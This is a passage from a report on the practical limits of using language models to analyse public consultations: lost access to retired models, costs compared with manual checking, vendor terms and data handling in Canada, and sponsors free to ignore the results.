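The best-documented loss is access to the model. Palomo Hernández couldn't use the Habermas Machine, so he had to base his criticism on the published papers and couldn't test, for instance, how it handles a group that refuses to compromise. Teams that used GPT-4 lost their access when OpenAI retired the model.

Price has probably mattered less. Consult's run on 50,000 responses cost £240, or about half a penny each. The UK government estimates that manual analysis takes 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million, which is about £267 a day. At that rate, the 22 hours of checking cost nearly £800, more than three times as much as the run. A vendor could double its price without changing the total much. Dependence on a vendor's pricing is only a possibility here, because these figures don't show a vendor raising its price for a public body.

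Terms of use determine who may use a service and what happens to the data. OpenAI no longer lets new users fine-tune its models. In Canada, Attard-Frost points out that respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers, and that the ministry didn't say whether anyone used those answers for training or sent them abroad. Three of the four models came from American companies.

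A sponsor can also ignore the result, whoever owns the model. OpenAI's grant projects were not binding, and Anthropic used only one of the public's principles to train Claude 3. In Canada, the ministry's conclusions echoed much of what the prime minister and the AI minister had advocated before the consultation, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. The public may have agreed with them, but the consultation summary doesn't give the number of people who held each view, so readers can't tell from it whether the government listened. Using an open-weight model would have removed the dependence on four vendors, but the government could still have chosen which answers to act on.
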